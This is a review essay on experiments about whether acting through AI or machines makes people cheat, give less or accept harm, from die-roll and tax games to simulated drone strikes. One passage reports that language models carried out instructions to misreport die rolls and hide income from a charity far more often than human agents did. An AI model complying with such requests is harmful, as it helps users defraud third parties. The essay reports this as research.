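Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

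In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three used a simple computer program that reported for them, and each group instructed it in a different way:

- **Rules:** participants stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible results.
- **Examples:** participants chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated and one always reported a six.
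- **Goals:** participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second experiment, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the three program groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did. The table shows how many people were completely honest. Its last three rows cover only those who used the program.

| Who reported, and how | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
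|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | 95% |
| The program, following rules | State which false numbers to report | about 75% |
| The program, trained on examples | Pick a dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| The program, pursuing a goal | Turn the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | 12–16% |

People who chose to use the program in one experiment cheated about as often as people who had to use it in the other. If dishonest people had been especially keen to use it, those who chose it should have cheated more.

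People did not seek out vaguer ways to instruct the program, though they took advantage of them once they had them. About half chose the program whichever way they had to instruct it. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would choose it when they could use examples or goals, because these leave more room to deny having asked for a lie.

### What changed along with the machine

Honesty was about 80 percentage points lower among people who used the dial than among those who reported for themselves. It was 20 points lower among people who gave the machine rules. This smaller drop is the best evidence in these experiments that acting through a machine matters in itself, because rules leave nothing vague. A participant who wanted to cheat had to specify that a two, for example, should become a six. Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to drop with rules.

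Even in this comparison, the groups differ in more than who reports the rolls. To earn the maximum, a person who reports for herself has to lie about every roll that isn't a six, just after seeing it. A person who writes rules decides how to report all the possible results at once. Settling on a dishonest policy may be easier than telling one lie after another, with or without a machine. The researchers could have tested this by asking another group to write rules and then follow those rules themselves when reporting the rolls.

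The other 60 points came as the instructions became less explicit. Köbis and colleagues explain this through moral cost, the damage to self-image that people expect from acting wrongly. Someone who writes "report six when I roll a two" can hardly avoid seeing that she has asked for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compares this to telling someone to minimise your tax bill and then looking the other way.

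The recruiter could do something similar. She might never write a rule that rejects everyone over fifty, but she could tell the software to favour applicants likely to stay for twenty years. She may know that this will have much the same result, but the request sounds more respectable.

The dial also made it easy to be counted as a cheat, because only one of its seven positions was honest. Someone who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing that position, which is close to the share of participants who did. Careless choices can't explain the whole result, because Köbis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they analysed the numbers reported instead of the share of honest people. But the low percentage makes the cheating look more extreme than it was, because a participant who moved the dial one position counted as a partial cheat, just like one who moved it five.

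Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned how people gave instructions, so the experiment shows that the interface affected cheating. It can't show that people cheated because of how responsible they felt, since the researchers measured that feeling but didn't manipulate it. After the task, they asked participants how responsible they felt for their choices, and about guilt, control and fear of punishment. They treated these ratings as exploratory and found no clear interpretation for them.

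Clearer ratings would not have shown whether feeling less responsible makes people cheat, either. Someone who has just taken an extra 25 cents has a reason to say that the machine was responsible, so they could be giving a low rating to excuse the cheating.

### Vague instructions or apparent permission?

A simple formula helps to separate the explanations. Like the checking rule, it is only an illustration:

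moral cost = r × w × q

Here r is how responsible a person feels for the result, w is how wrong she thinks it is, and q is how sure she is that her instruction will produce it. If she cheats when the gain is greater than the moral cost, lowering any of the three can make her cheat. The claim about felt responsibility concerns only r, while vague instructions lower q and apparent permission lowers w. For example, a person who believes the experimenters want her to maximise profit can feel entirely responsible for doing so and have no qualms about it.

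In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues point out that the original ways of giving instructions differ too much to reveal the psychological mechanism. They therefore gave all 788 participants the dial, in the form of a seven-position slider, and varied vagueness and wording separately.

The first was how much participants knew about the program. Half saw a table showing what it would report at each setting for ten sample rolls, and they could try as many settings as they liked before choosing. The table did not make them more honest, as it should have if people cheat because they can avoid knowing exactly what they are asking for. The average setting was 4.28 out of 7 with the table and 4.09 without it, which was not a significant difference. Participants with the table did use it, looking at an average of 7.5 settings before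 choosing, compared with 2.8 for the others.

The second was the wording. For half the participants, the ends of the slider said "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". This made a clear difference:

| | "Accuracy" to "profit" | "Honesty" to "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| Average setting, from 1 (honest) to 7 | 4.80 | 3.56 |
| Chose the fully honest setting | 11% | 30% |
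| Chose the most dishonest setting | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus, from £0.35 to £0.60 | £0.51 | £0.46 |

The machine, the payments and the participant's role were the same under both sets of labels, so the labels caused the difference in cheating. The simplest explanation is that they changed how wrong the act seemed. Engelmann and colleagues ask what could be wrong with maximising profit in a paid online experiment, and many participants may have asked themselves the same question.

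But the labels could have worked in two ways. Participants can infer from the word "cheating" that the researchers disapprove, which removes the apparent permission. The word also makes it harder for them to choose that end of the slider and still think of themselves as honest. The second effect is closer to Köbis and colleagues' explanation. A study could separate the two effects by keeping the "profit" label but telling participants beforehand that the researchers consider any false report cheating.

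The wording can't be the whole explanation. Under the harsher labels, 70% of participants still asked for at least some false reporting, whereas only 5% of people in the original experiments cheated when they reported for themselves. The comparison is rough because the participants and payments differed, but it suggests that something about the slider encouraged cheating even when the labels made the dishonesty plain. The cause may have been the machine, or it may have been that the slider prompted people to cheat by offering six dishonest settings, whereas people who report their own rolls have to think of lying themselves.

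### Asking a machine or asking a person

People may cheat through machines because a machine takes on some of the responsibility. Research on delegation between people suggests that another person often does this just as well. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose the agents who would give away the least.

In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write two sets of instructions for reporting the die rolls, one for a human and one for a chatbot. Afterwards, the participants said what they had meant each to report. They had asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more from the chatbot than from the human.

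People who instructed the machine in ordinary language cheated about as often as those who gave it explicit rules, and much less than those who used the dial. Köbis and colleagues had listed ordinary language among the interfaces that allow vague requests, since a participant could write "get me as much as you can". These participants had also watched short videos of dishonest reporting beforehand, which might have suggested that it was acceptable. The chance to be vague was evidently not enough to produce the cheating seen with the dial. Perhaps people find it harder to write a dishonest request than to select one that somebody else has worded.

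A fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. In symbols:

final payment = income earned − 0.35 × income declared

Every dollar a participant hid therefore gained her 35 cents and cost the charity the same amount, so this cheating had an identifiable victim. Again, each participant wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. They intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

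That difference was statistically significant but small, worth less than a cent to the participant on an income of one dollar. Other people who read the instructions without knowing who they were for saw no difference in how dishonest the instructions were.

Because everyone wrote to both a human and a machine, these studies may understate the difference. Someone who has just told a person to be honest might feel uncomfortable telling a machine to lie. Even so, these studies give little support to the idea that people can shift responsibility onto a machine much more easily than onto another person. The large effects in the first two studies came from comparing using a machine with doing the task alone.

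The machines followed instructions to cheat much more often than the humans did. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though doing so could earn them money. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

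This means machines can increase harm even when people feel no less responsible. If the recruiter asks a colleague to discard every applicant over fifty, the colleague may object, but a program that follows instructions will do it. She may feel equally responsible for the discrimination in both cases.

### When people choose to involve an AI

Tontrup and Sprigman studied generosity in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a code needed for payment. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants chose to use ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less.

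Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used the AI to make keeping the money feel less wrong. But participants chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the rest from the start.

Suppose, as an invented example, that without AI, 35 out of 100 people would give $2 and the other 65 would give $4, for an average of $3.30. Researchers then offer an AI, and exactly the 35 less generous people accept it. If nobody changes how much they give, the average is still $3.30 and the AI has had no effect. But the AI users give $2 and the others give $4, so comparing the two groups makes it look as if the AI halved people's generosity.

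Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising who gets the offer, then comparing everyone who received it, including those who turned it down, with everyone who did not receive it. If the average gift is lower among those who received the offer, the offer has changed what people do. In the example, the offer would not lower the average gift.

Tontrup and Sprigman have a reasonable reply to the worry about selection. Participants with a more prosocial outlook, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve the AI. Selection alone should therefore have led the AI users to give more than other people, but they gave less.

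This only partly solves the problem, because equally prosocial people can still want different things on a given day. For example, one of two equally generous people might be short of money this month. She wants to keep most of the $10 but feels bad about it, so she uses the AI. Without the AI, she might have kept most of it anyway and felt worse.

The study also had a control condition that followed the same procedure but replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program. Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to varying responsibility itself, because people are unlikely to think a simple program can be responsible for anything, while some may think ChatGPT can. Both put the same distance between giver and recipient, so distance alone could not explain a difference between the two conditions. But ChatGPT differs from the program in other ways too. For example, it is more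 interesting to use, which might attract a different sort of person.

Participants who were more likely to involve the AI also held it more responsible for the transfer. This fits the idea that they used the AI to avoid responsibility, but blaming it may again have been an excuse.

### The demand for handing over a moral decision

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied delegation when participants had no selfish reason to delegate. Participants were asked to choose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect their own payment. Participants could make it themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another participant depending on their group, and the researchers carried out one decision in ten.

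More people handed over the decision when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. In the first study, of 800 people, mostly students, 17% gave it to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. The figures were 27.8% and 18.3% in a second study with much larger samples from Germany and the United States.

In the first study, people's stated reasons don't suggest that the extra demand for the AI came from a wish to escape responsibility. Of the people who delegated to a human, 44% mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to an AI. Because many more people chose the AI, these percentages imply about 12 and 13 people. Most of the difference in how many people delegated came from the belief that the delegate would make a better decision, which about 30 people said of the AI and only one said of the human.

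Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. In the second study, they told some participants that the decision was hypothetical. People who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). People who could delegate to a human rated AI the same in both cases. The researchers infer that people talk themselves into trusting an AI when they have a real and burdensome decision to delegate. If so, trust and responsibility are not entirely separate explanations, because wanting to avoid responsibility could lead people to trust the AI.

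A real donation also made people slightly more likely to delegate to the AI (29.7% against 25.9%), which fits the idea that they wanted to escape the burden. But it made people less likely to delegate to a human (15.9% against 20.7%), which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. A general wish to avoid responsibility, or the effort of deciding, should have increased both kinds of delegation.

People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a 5-point scale that combined how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how much moral obligation they felt. The difference was 0.24 points larger when they delegated to an AI. People gave these ratings after making the decision, so the ratings don't show that people delegated in order to feel less responsible.

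Nobody in these studies did anything wrong, because both donations help children whether a person or an AI chooses between them. The results show that some people like to hand over difficult moral decisions, but not that they behave worse when they can do so.

People do not always prefer delegating to a machine over delegating to a person. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes an experiment in which people could delegate a task that affected somebody else, and reports no significant difference between delegating to humans and to artificial agents. Their decisions seemed to depend on how delegating would affect that other person. According to Hüholt and Szech, people in that experiment also punished a delegator less for a bad outcome when a machine had caused it. But participants did not seem to anticipate this when they chose.

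Köbis and colleagues had participants report die rolls or income themselves and also instruct a human and a machine to do it. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. Honest participants were the most likely to say this, but most of those who had cheated said it too. The cheaters' preference is surprising if using a machine makes cheating much more comfortable, although these participants had given their instructions in ordinary language rather than with the dial.

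### Cheating through a machine and cheating a machine

In all these experiments, the machine worked for the person who might cheat. People also behave differently when the machine is the other party, but evidence of that is easy to confuse with evidence about delegation. A shopper who keeps quiet about a mistake at an automated till has not delegated anything, because she alone decides whether to speak up.

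*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied this with imagined situations. In the first study, 128 people read that a restaurant had undercharged them. They rated their intention not to take advantage of the mistake at 5.00 out of 7 when a waitress had made it and 4.12 when an AI system had.

In the second study, 303 people imagined getting home and finding that a shop had charged them $1.69 for something priced at $16.90.

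| Who or what handled the payment | Intention to report the error, out of 7 | Expected guilt if they did not, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human cashier | 5.60 | 5.52 |
| AI checkout | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Self-checkout machine | 4.48 | 4.83 |

People did not think the shop was less likely to discover the error when a machine had made it, so fear of being caught doesn't explain the pattern. Giroux and colleagues attribute the pattern to guilt. In their first study, a mediation analysis found that the machine had an indirect effect through guilt, and its remaining effect was no longer significant once guilt was accounted for.

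The guilt scale in the first study partly measured felt responsibility, because it asked people whether they would feel "irresponsible" and "accountable" as well as guilty. People therefore expected to feel less responsible even though no machine was helping them or acting for them. Giroux and colleagues think people see dealings with a machine as a plain exchange, and so feel less obliged to look after the other side.

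The self-checkout result is especially hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility. Customers do more of the work themselves at a self-checkout than when a cashier serves them, so if guilt depended on how much of the action was their own, they should feel it most strongly there. Instead, guilt was lowest at the self-checkout, although it did not differ significantly between the two machines.

The study did not manipulate guilt, a common weakness in mediation analyses, and its ratings of guilt and intention may express the same attitude. Guilt also did not explain why people's intentions differed significantly between the AI checkout and the self-checkout. Participants had no real money to return, so the study measured only what they said they would do.

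*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine, so a shop with automated tills might see more dishonesty partly because it attracts dishonest customers. In the paper's own study, people behaved more prosocially when they acted through agents.

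The two situations can occur together, when one person uses a machine and another has to deal with it. In the lending experiment in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, and the drop was larger when the lender had delegated it to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers explained this by saying the lender had not put in much effort or been very involved. The borrowers behaved badly although no machine was acting for them, and their reason was about what they owed the lender.

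## Does AI advice make people readier to harm others?

An AI adviser makes its recommendation before the person decides what to do, whereas people who cheat through a machine usually know what they want before it acts. In simulated and hypothetical decisions, AI advice can make people either more or less likely to choose to harm others. Military cadets felt less responsible when a system helped them decide whether to attack, but there is little sign that this feeling made them attack more often. The experimenters never varied how responsible people felt independently of the advice, so these studies don't test whether feeling less responsible itself leads to harm.

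### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. Cummings was thinking mainly of weapons and medical systems.

The first part of Cummings's argument is about distance. Someone who redirects a missile from a thousand miles away sees symbols on a screen and knows only in the abstract that people will suffer. The second is that operators who treat the computer as an authority may feel that the decision belongs to it. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that helps estimate when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who withdraws life support could tell herself that the computer made the decision. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but Cummings thought overworked staff might come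 to follow it by default if it was usually right.

She also criticised a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could make planning people's deaths feel more like playing a game.

Cummings relied on earlier work instead of running her own experiment. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% did when the victim was somewhere else. She also cited the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported almost no refusals to fire from long range but many in hand-to-hand combat, and interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

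The first two pieces of evidence concern distance, and neither involved advice from a machine. A drone operator is just as far from the target whether or not software recommends a strike, so these findings can't show what the recommendation adds. The interviews are more relevant, but they concern blame for errors, not willingness to cause harm. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by Petersen and Almor that has the same limitation. In it, people assigned responsibility for harm differently when they read that "Dr. AI advised" something than when they read that someone had used an AI system to advise. The wording most affected people with little experience of such systems.

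Cummings acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand how acting through computers affects people's sense of moral responsibility. To isolate the effect of advice, an experiment has to keep the operator's distance from the target the same and change only the advice.

### Less responsibility, but not more attacks

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, did this with 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. The cadets played drone operators and looked at a schematic radar display of allied troops. When an enemy appeared, they could attack or hold fire. If they held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, they would kill the enemy, but in the morally difficult trials they might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability between 10% and 50%. The expected loss from attacking is:

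expected allied deaths = allies nearby × probability of killing them

With 10 allies nearby and a probability of 30%, the expected loss from attacking is 3 lives, which is fewer than would be lost by holding fire. With 20 allies and a probability of 40%, the expected loss from attacking rises to 8, so holding fire is better.

Each cadet completed three blocks of trials with different amounts of help. In one block, the system only marked the area around the enemy. In another, it also showed a scale of the risk to allies. In the third, it recommended whether to attack, based on which choice had the lower expected loss. After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions.

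| Help from the system | Felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 | Choices with the lowest expected loss, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Marked area only | 84 | 94.1% |
| Marked area and risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Marked area and recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

Cadets felt significantly less responsible with either kind of extra help than with the marked area alone. Salatino and colleagues had expected lower responsibility to change how often cadets attacked, with more attacks as the system did more. But the amount of help had no significant effect on attacks (p = 0.07) or on temporal binding, so the implicit measure of agency again did not match the responsibility ratings.

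The design makes this a useful test of whether people become more aggressive. Each block had 15 morally difficult trials. According to the formula, attacking was better in seven, holding fire was better in seven, and the two were equal in one. Someone who always minimised expected deaths would attack in 47% to 53% of these trials, with or without the recommendations. If feeling less responsible had made the cadets readier to fire, they should have attacked more often than that. They attacked in 54% of the difficult trials, averaged over all three blocks, so they seem to have weighed the odds fairly well throughout.

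When the cadets had the recommendation, they felt least responsible and most often chose the option with the lowest expected loss. The improvement over having only the marked area was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that their decisions got worse.

Still, with only 31 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Salatino and colleagues also suspect that the risks were too easy to calculate. When people can calculate the best choice, their feelings may have little influence on what they choose. The cadets also never saw the results of their decisions, and the people they might have killed by mistake were fellow soldiers, whom they had good reason to protect.

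### An aggressive AI and a conservative one

In a later experiment by the same team, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators and decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI in one block, with an aggressive AI in another and with a conservative AI in a third. They reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one, and the AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials.

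This combination is a problem for the simplest form of Cummings's argument. If feeling less responsible were enough to make people readier to attack, both AIs should have led to more attacks. If the cadets were following advice, the aggressive AI should have led to more attacks and the conservative AI to fewer. The paper's conclusion, that the AI's behaviour influenced the decisions, fits the second pattern better. If the cadets felt less responsible with both AIs, that alone can't explain why the AIs had different effects, unless they felt much less responsible with one than with the other.

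But feeling less responsible might make people more willing to follow whatever the machine recommends, much as people can feel less agency when they act on orders. A conservative AI would then make an operator less dangerous and an aggressive one would make her more dangerous, in both cases because she felt less responsible and so followed the advice. Comparing the two AIs can't rule this out.

The implicit measure adds little here. Implicit agency was higher in the morally difficult trials than in the others, but in the team's earlier experiment temporal binding was weaker in the difficult trials. A programming flaw in the earlier experiment may have spread the time intervals unevenly between types of trial, which could explain the difference. This analysis also compares difficult decisions with easy ones, so it doesn't show the effect of working with an AI.

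### Deciding in four seconds

Operators under time pressure might feel even less responsible and rely even more on the machine. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. This time, the scenarios included risks to civilians and infrastructure as well as allies. After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility.

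The average responsibility rating was 69 with AI and 75 without it, on the scale from −100 to 100. It was slightly lower with 4 seconds than with 15 (71 against 73). Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult trials, 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. The type of trial is the only factor that the paper reports as affecting how often people attacked. It reports no such effect for AI advice, although the advice lowered responsibility ratings.

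But an overall attack rate can hide bad decisions. If an AI leads people to launch some strikes they should have avoided and to cancel the same number that were justified, the rate doesn't change. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a very similar experiment with cadets and officers, examined cases where the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not increase this effect.

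Of the experiments with soldiers, this one gives the clearest sign that AI advice can lead to worse moral choices. Honest uncertainty is less likely to explain the result, because the mistakes were supposed to be obvious. But the preprint also complicates the idea that people chose worse because they felt less responsible. Participants generally felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had little time, yet they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong. If that means they felt more responsible in those cases, the low ratings and the bad choices did not occur together. And if having less time made them feel less responsible without making them follow the AI more, a lower sense of responsibility did not come with more reliance on the AI. The two time-pressure papers may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

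Neither *Fire! Do Not Fire!* nor the conference paper on time pressure reports whether the people whose sense of responsibility fell most also changed their choices most. Even if they did, that would only be a correlation.

### Changing one's mind about a target

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone experiments in which random advice from a robot had a very large effect on decisions to kill. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

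The robot described itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. They did not know that it disagreed with them at random on half the trials, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| | First experiment, 135 people | Second experiment, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
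| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or a projection. In the second, which was online, people gave way slightly more often to robots that talked with them than to one that showed its answer as text (about 68% versus 65%).

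People could defer to the AI like this and still care a great deal about not killing civilians. They thought their first answers were little better than guesses, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average. Those who changed their minds had started out less confident than those who did not (49 versus 66 in the first experiment). A person who badly wants to avoid killing children, but isn't sure what she saw, has good reason to listen to a second opinion, and her mistake is to overestimate how good that opinion is.

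There is also direct evidence that participants cared about the victims. They were less likely to change their answer to follow the AI's advice when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, so they were more reluctant to switch to a strike than to decide against one. People who had stopped caring would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently.

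An invented example shows how such people could still do more harm. Suppose they plan to strike 100 places they identify as holding enemies and spare 100 they identify as holding civilians, and are right about 70 of each. The robot disputes half of each group at random. They change their minds on 35 of the 50 disputed enemy identifications and 30 of the 50 disputed civilian ones, regardless of whether they were right at first. They are then slightly less ready to fire, with strikes falling from 100 to 95, but the number of strikes that hit civilians rises from 30 to about 40.

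Holbrook and colleagues think participants deferred to the robot because they believed it was competent. In the second experiment, participants rated the robots' ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.85. Those who rated the robots higher relative to themselves deferred more, though they gave these ratings after the task. Holbrook and colleagues analyzed participants' confidence and perceptions of the robot, but not how responsible they felt.

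If people defer to AI because they are uncertain, they should defer less when they can see the situation for themselves. Experiments at the University of New South Wales in Canberra in 2024 support this. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, participants in simulated battlefield scenes decided whether to shoot, with or without an AI that helped them see. The AI had no significant influence on their choices in fairly simple situations where they trusted their own senses.

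### Persuasion by people and machines

Advice can also change people's views about what is right. If the recruiter's software recommends rejecting an applicant and gives a reason, she may find the reason convincing and regard the rejection as entirely her own decision. The advice would then have changed her behaviour without making her feel less responsible.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied moral advice after participants had known their adviser for much longer than in most experiments. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot adviser (41 cadets) or a human one (21). They then chose among five options in a hypothetical war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with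 about 4 million deaths.

After giving a first answer, the cadets read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answers, and the rates were similar for those advised by the robot (49%) and by the human (48%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen returned to their first answer.

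In the first shift, the cadets who moved accepted more civilian deaths in exchange for fewer deaths overall. People who take moral questions seriously disagree about that exchange, so the shift shouldn't be read as a greater readiness to do harm. The second shift went the other way, towards protecting civilians. Tossell and colleagues found that the cadets explained their choices by citing outcomes, the duty to protect, their own values and trust in their teammate. Cadets who cited trust may have thought the adviser knew best, or they may have been glad to leave the decision to someone else.

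The robot and the human influenced the cadets about equally, so the results don't support the idea that machines are especially good at weakening people's morals. But with only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so it can't rule out that some cadets changed their answers just because they were asked repeatedly.

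In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar effects. One study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect moral rules, which usually forbid the sacrifice in such dilemmas, made people more likely to follow those rules. Advice to accept the sacrifice for the greater good had little effect. In a second study, about everyday dilemmas, people's choices shifted towards the advice they got, whether it was altruistic or selfish. The shift towards altruism is hard to explain if AI advice works only by making people feel less responsible.

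AI moral advice seems to influence people more when it includes reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, assigned 165 people in Russia to answer 18 moral dilemmas alone, alongside six actors posing as participants, or alongside a supposed AI. The AI was really a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. It gave one group only its answers, and gave another group a sentence or two of justification as well, such as a principle about minimising harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that most people would consider wrong.

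Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human group. The difference between the two AIs was large (0.8 standard deviations). The index is hard to interpret, however. The researchers counted closeness to a set of reference answers as conformity, but they derived those answers from people who had answered alone, and the actors and the AI were meant to contradict those people.

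If the result holds, it is consistent with persuasion, since people could blame either AI just as easily, but the one that gave reasons had more influence. But a reason can also serve as an excuse. Someone who already leans towards the harmful option may find it easier to choose when an AI offers a respectable principle for it, just as people found it easier to ask for profit than for cheating.

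## When does a machine make no difference, or make people fairer?

Sharing a decision with a machine sometimes has no clear effect on how selfish people are, and people who program a machine to act for them can be fairer or more cooperative than people who act for themselves. So people don't always behave worse when they involve a machine. But most of these experiments used simple programs instead of AI systems, and some of the encouraging results are weak.

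### Sharing a decision with a computer

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. Deciders chose between an equal split, which gave everyone €10, and a selfish option, which gave each decider €12 and the recipient €2.

The 399 participants were mostly students. Some deciders chose alone, some with another person and some with a computer. When two parties decided, the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose the selfish split as often as people had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. In the computer's place, an extra person with no say in the decision received the money a human partner would have earned.

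After choosing, deciders rated from 0 to 100 how responsible and how guilty they would feel if the selfish split went ahead. The table shows the differences between conditions, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Felt responsibility for the outcome | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with a human partner | 14.1 higher (7.6 to 20.5 higher) | 5.0 higher (6.1 lower to 16.1 higher) |
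| Computer partner, compared with a human partner | 2.4 lower (8.9 lower to 4.2 higher) | 0.9 higher (10.4 lower to 12.2 higher) |

People felt less responsible when they shared the decision, and it made little difference whether their partner was a person or a computer. The two rows together imply that people with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible than people who decided alone.

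People chose the selfish option least often when deciding alone, more often with a computer partner and most often with a human one, but none of these differences was significant. The experiment therefore shows that people felt less responsible, but not that they became more selfish.

Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment could easily have missed such a change, though. With about 61 deciders in each condition, it had a good chance of detecting only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more, such as 40% choosing selfishly in one condition and 65% in another. An earlier experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, which also required two human deciders to agree, found a larger gap, with 26% choosing selfishly alone and 65% together. Kirchkamp and Strobel would probably have detected a gap of that size, but might have missed an effect half that size.

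The responsibility ratings are more precise, and they help interpret the earlier finding that people at an imaginary bank took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Those participants had to divide a fixed total of responsibility between themselves and their teammate, so giving the AI less meant taking more. Kirchkamp and Strobel used separate scales, and their deciders gave a computer partner about 15 points less responsibility than a human one but did not take more themselves. The forced division may therefore explain part of the earlier result, although one study involved a mistake and the other a deliberate choice.

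The study's conference paper, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the abstract of its journal article, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports none. The earlier claim may refer to a separate question about the other person's earnings. Deciders felt 19 points more responsible for those earnings when a computer made the second choice, which is reasonable because the other person then had no say.

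### Programming an agent to bargain

The computer in that experiment was a partner. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) instead studied people who instructed a program, or agent, to act for them. The agent did only what its owner specified.

Participants played two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their own share even after a rejection, so a player who rejects an offer in protest is the only one who loses anything.

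In the first experiment, 197 people recruited online had 20 tickets to divide in each game, for lotteries worth $30. Those who programmed an agent offered 7.22 tickets on average, and those who played directly offered 6.39. The difference is small, about 4% of the tickets, and the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.043).

The next experiment, with 198 people, produced a larger difference. Participants received offers of only two or three tickets out of 20. People who played directly accepted 62% of the time, while people who had programmed an agent accepted 39%.

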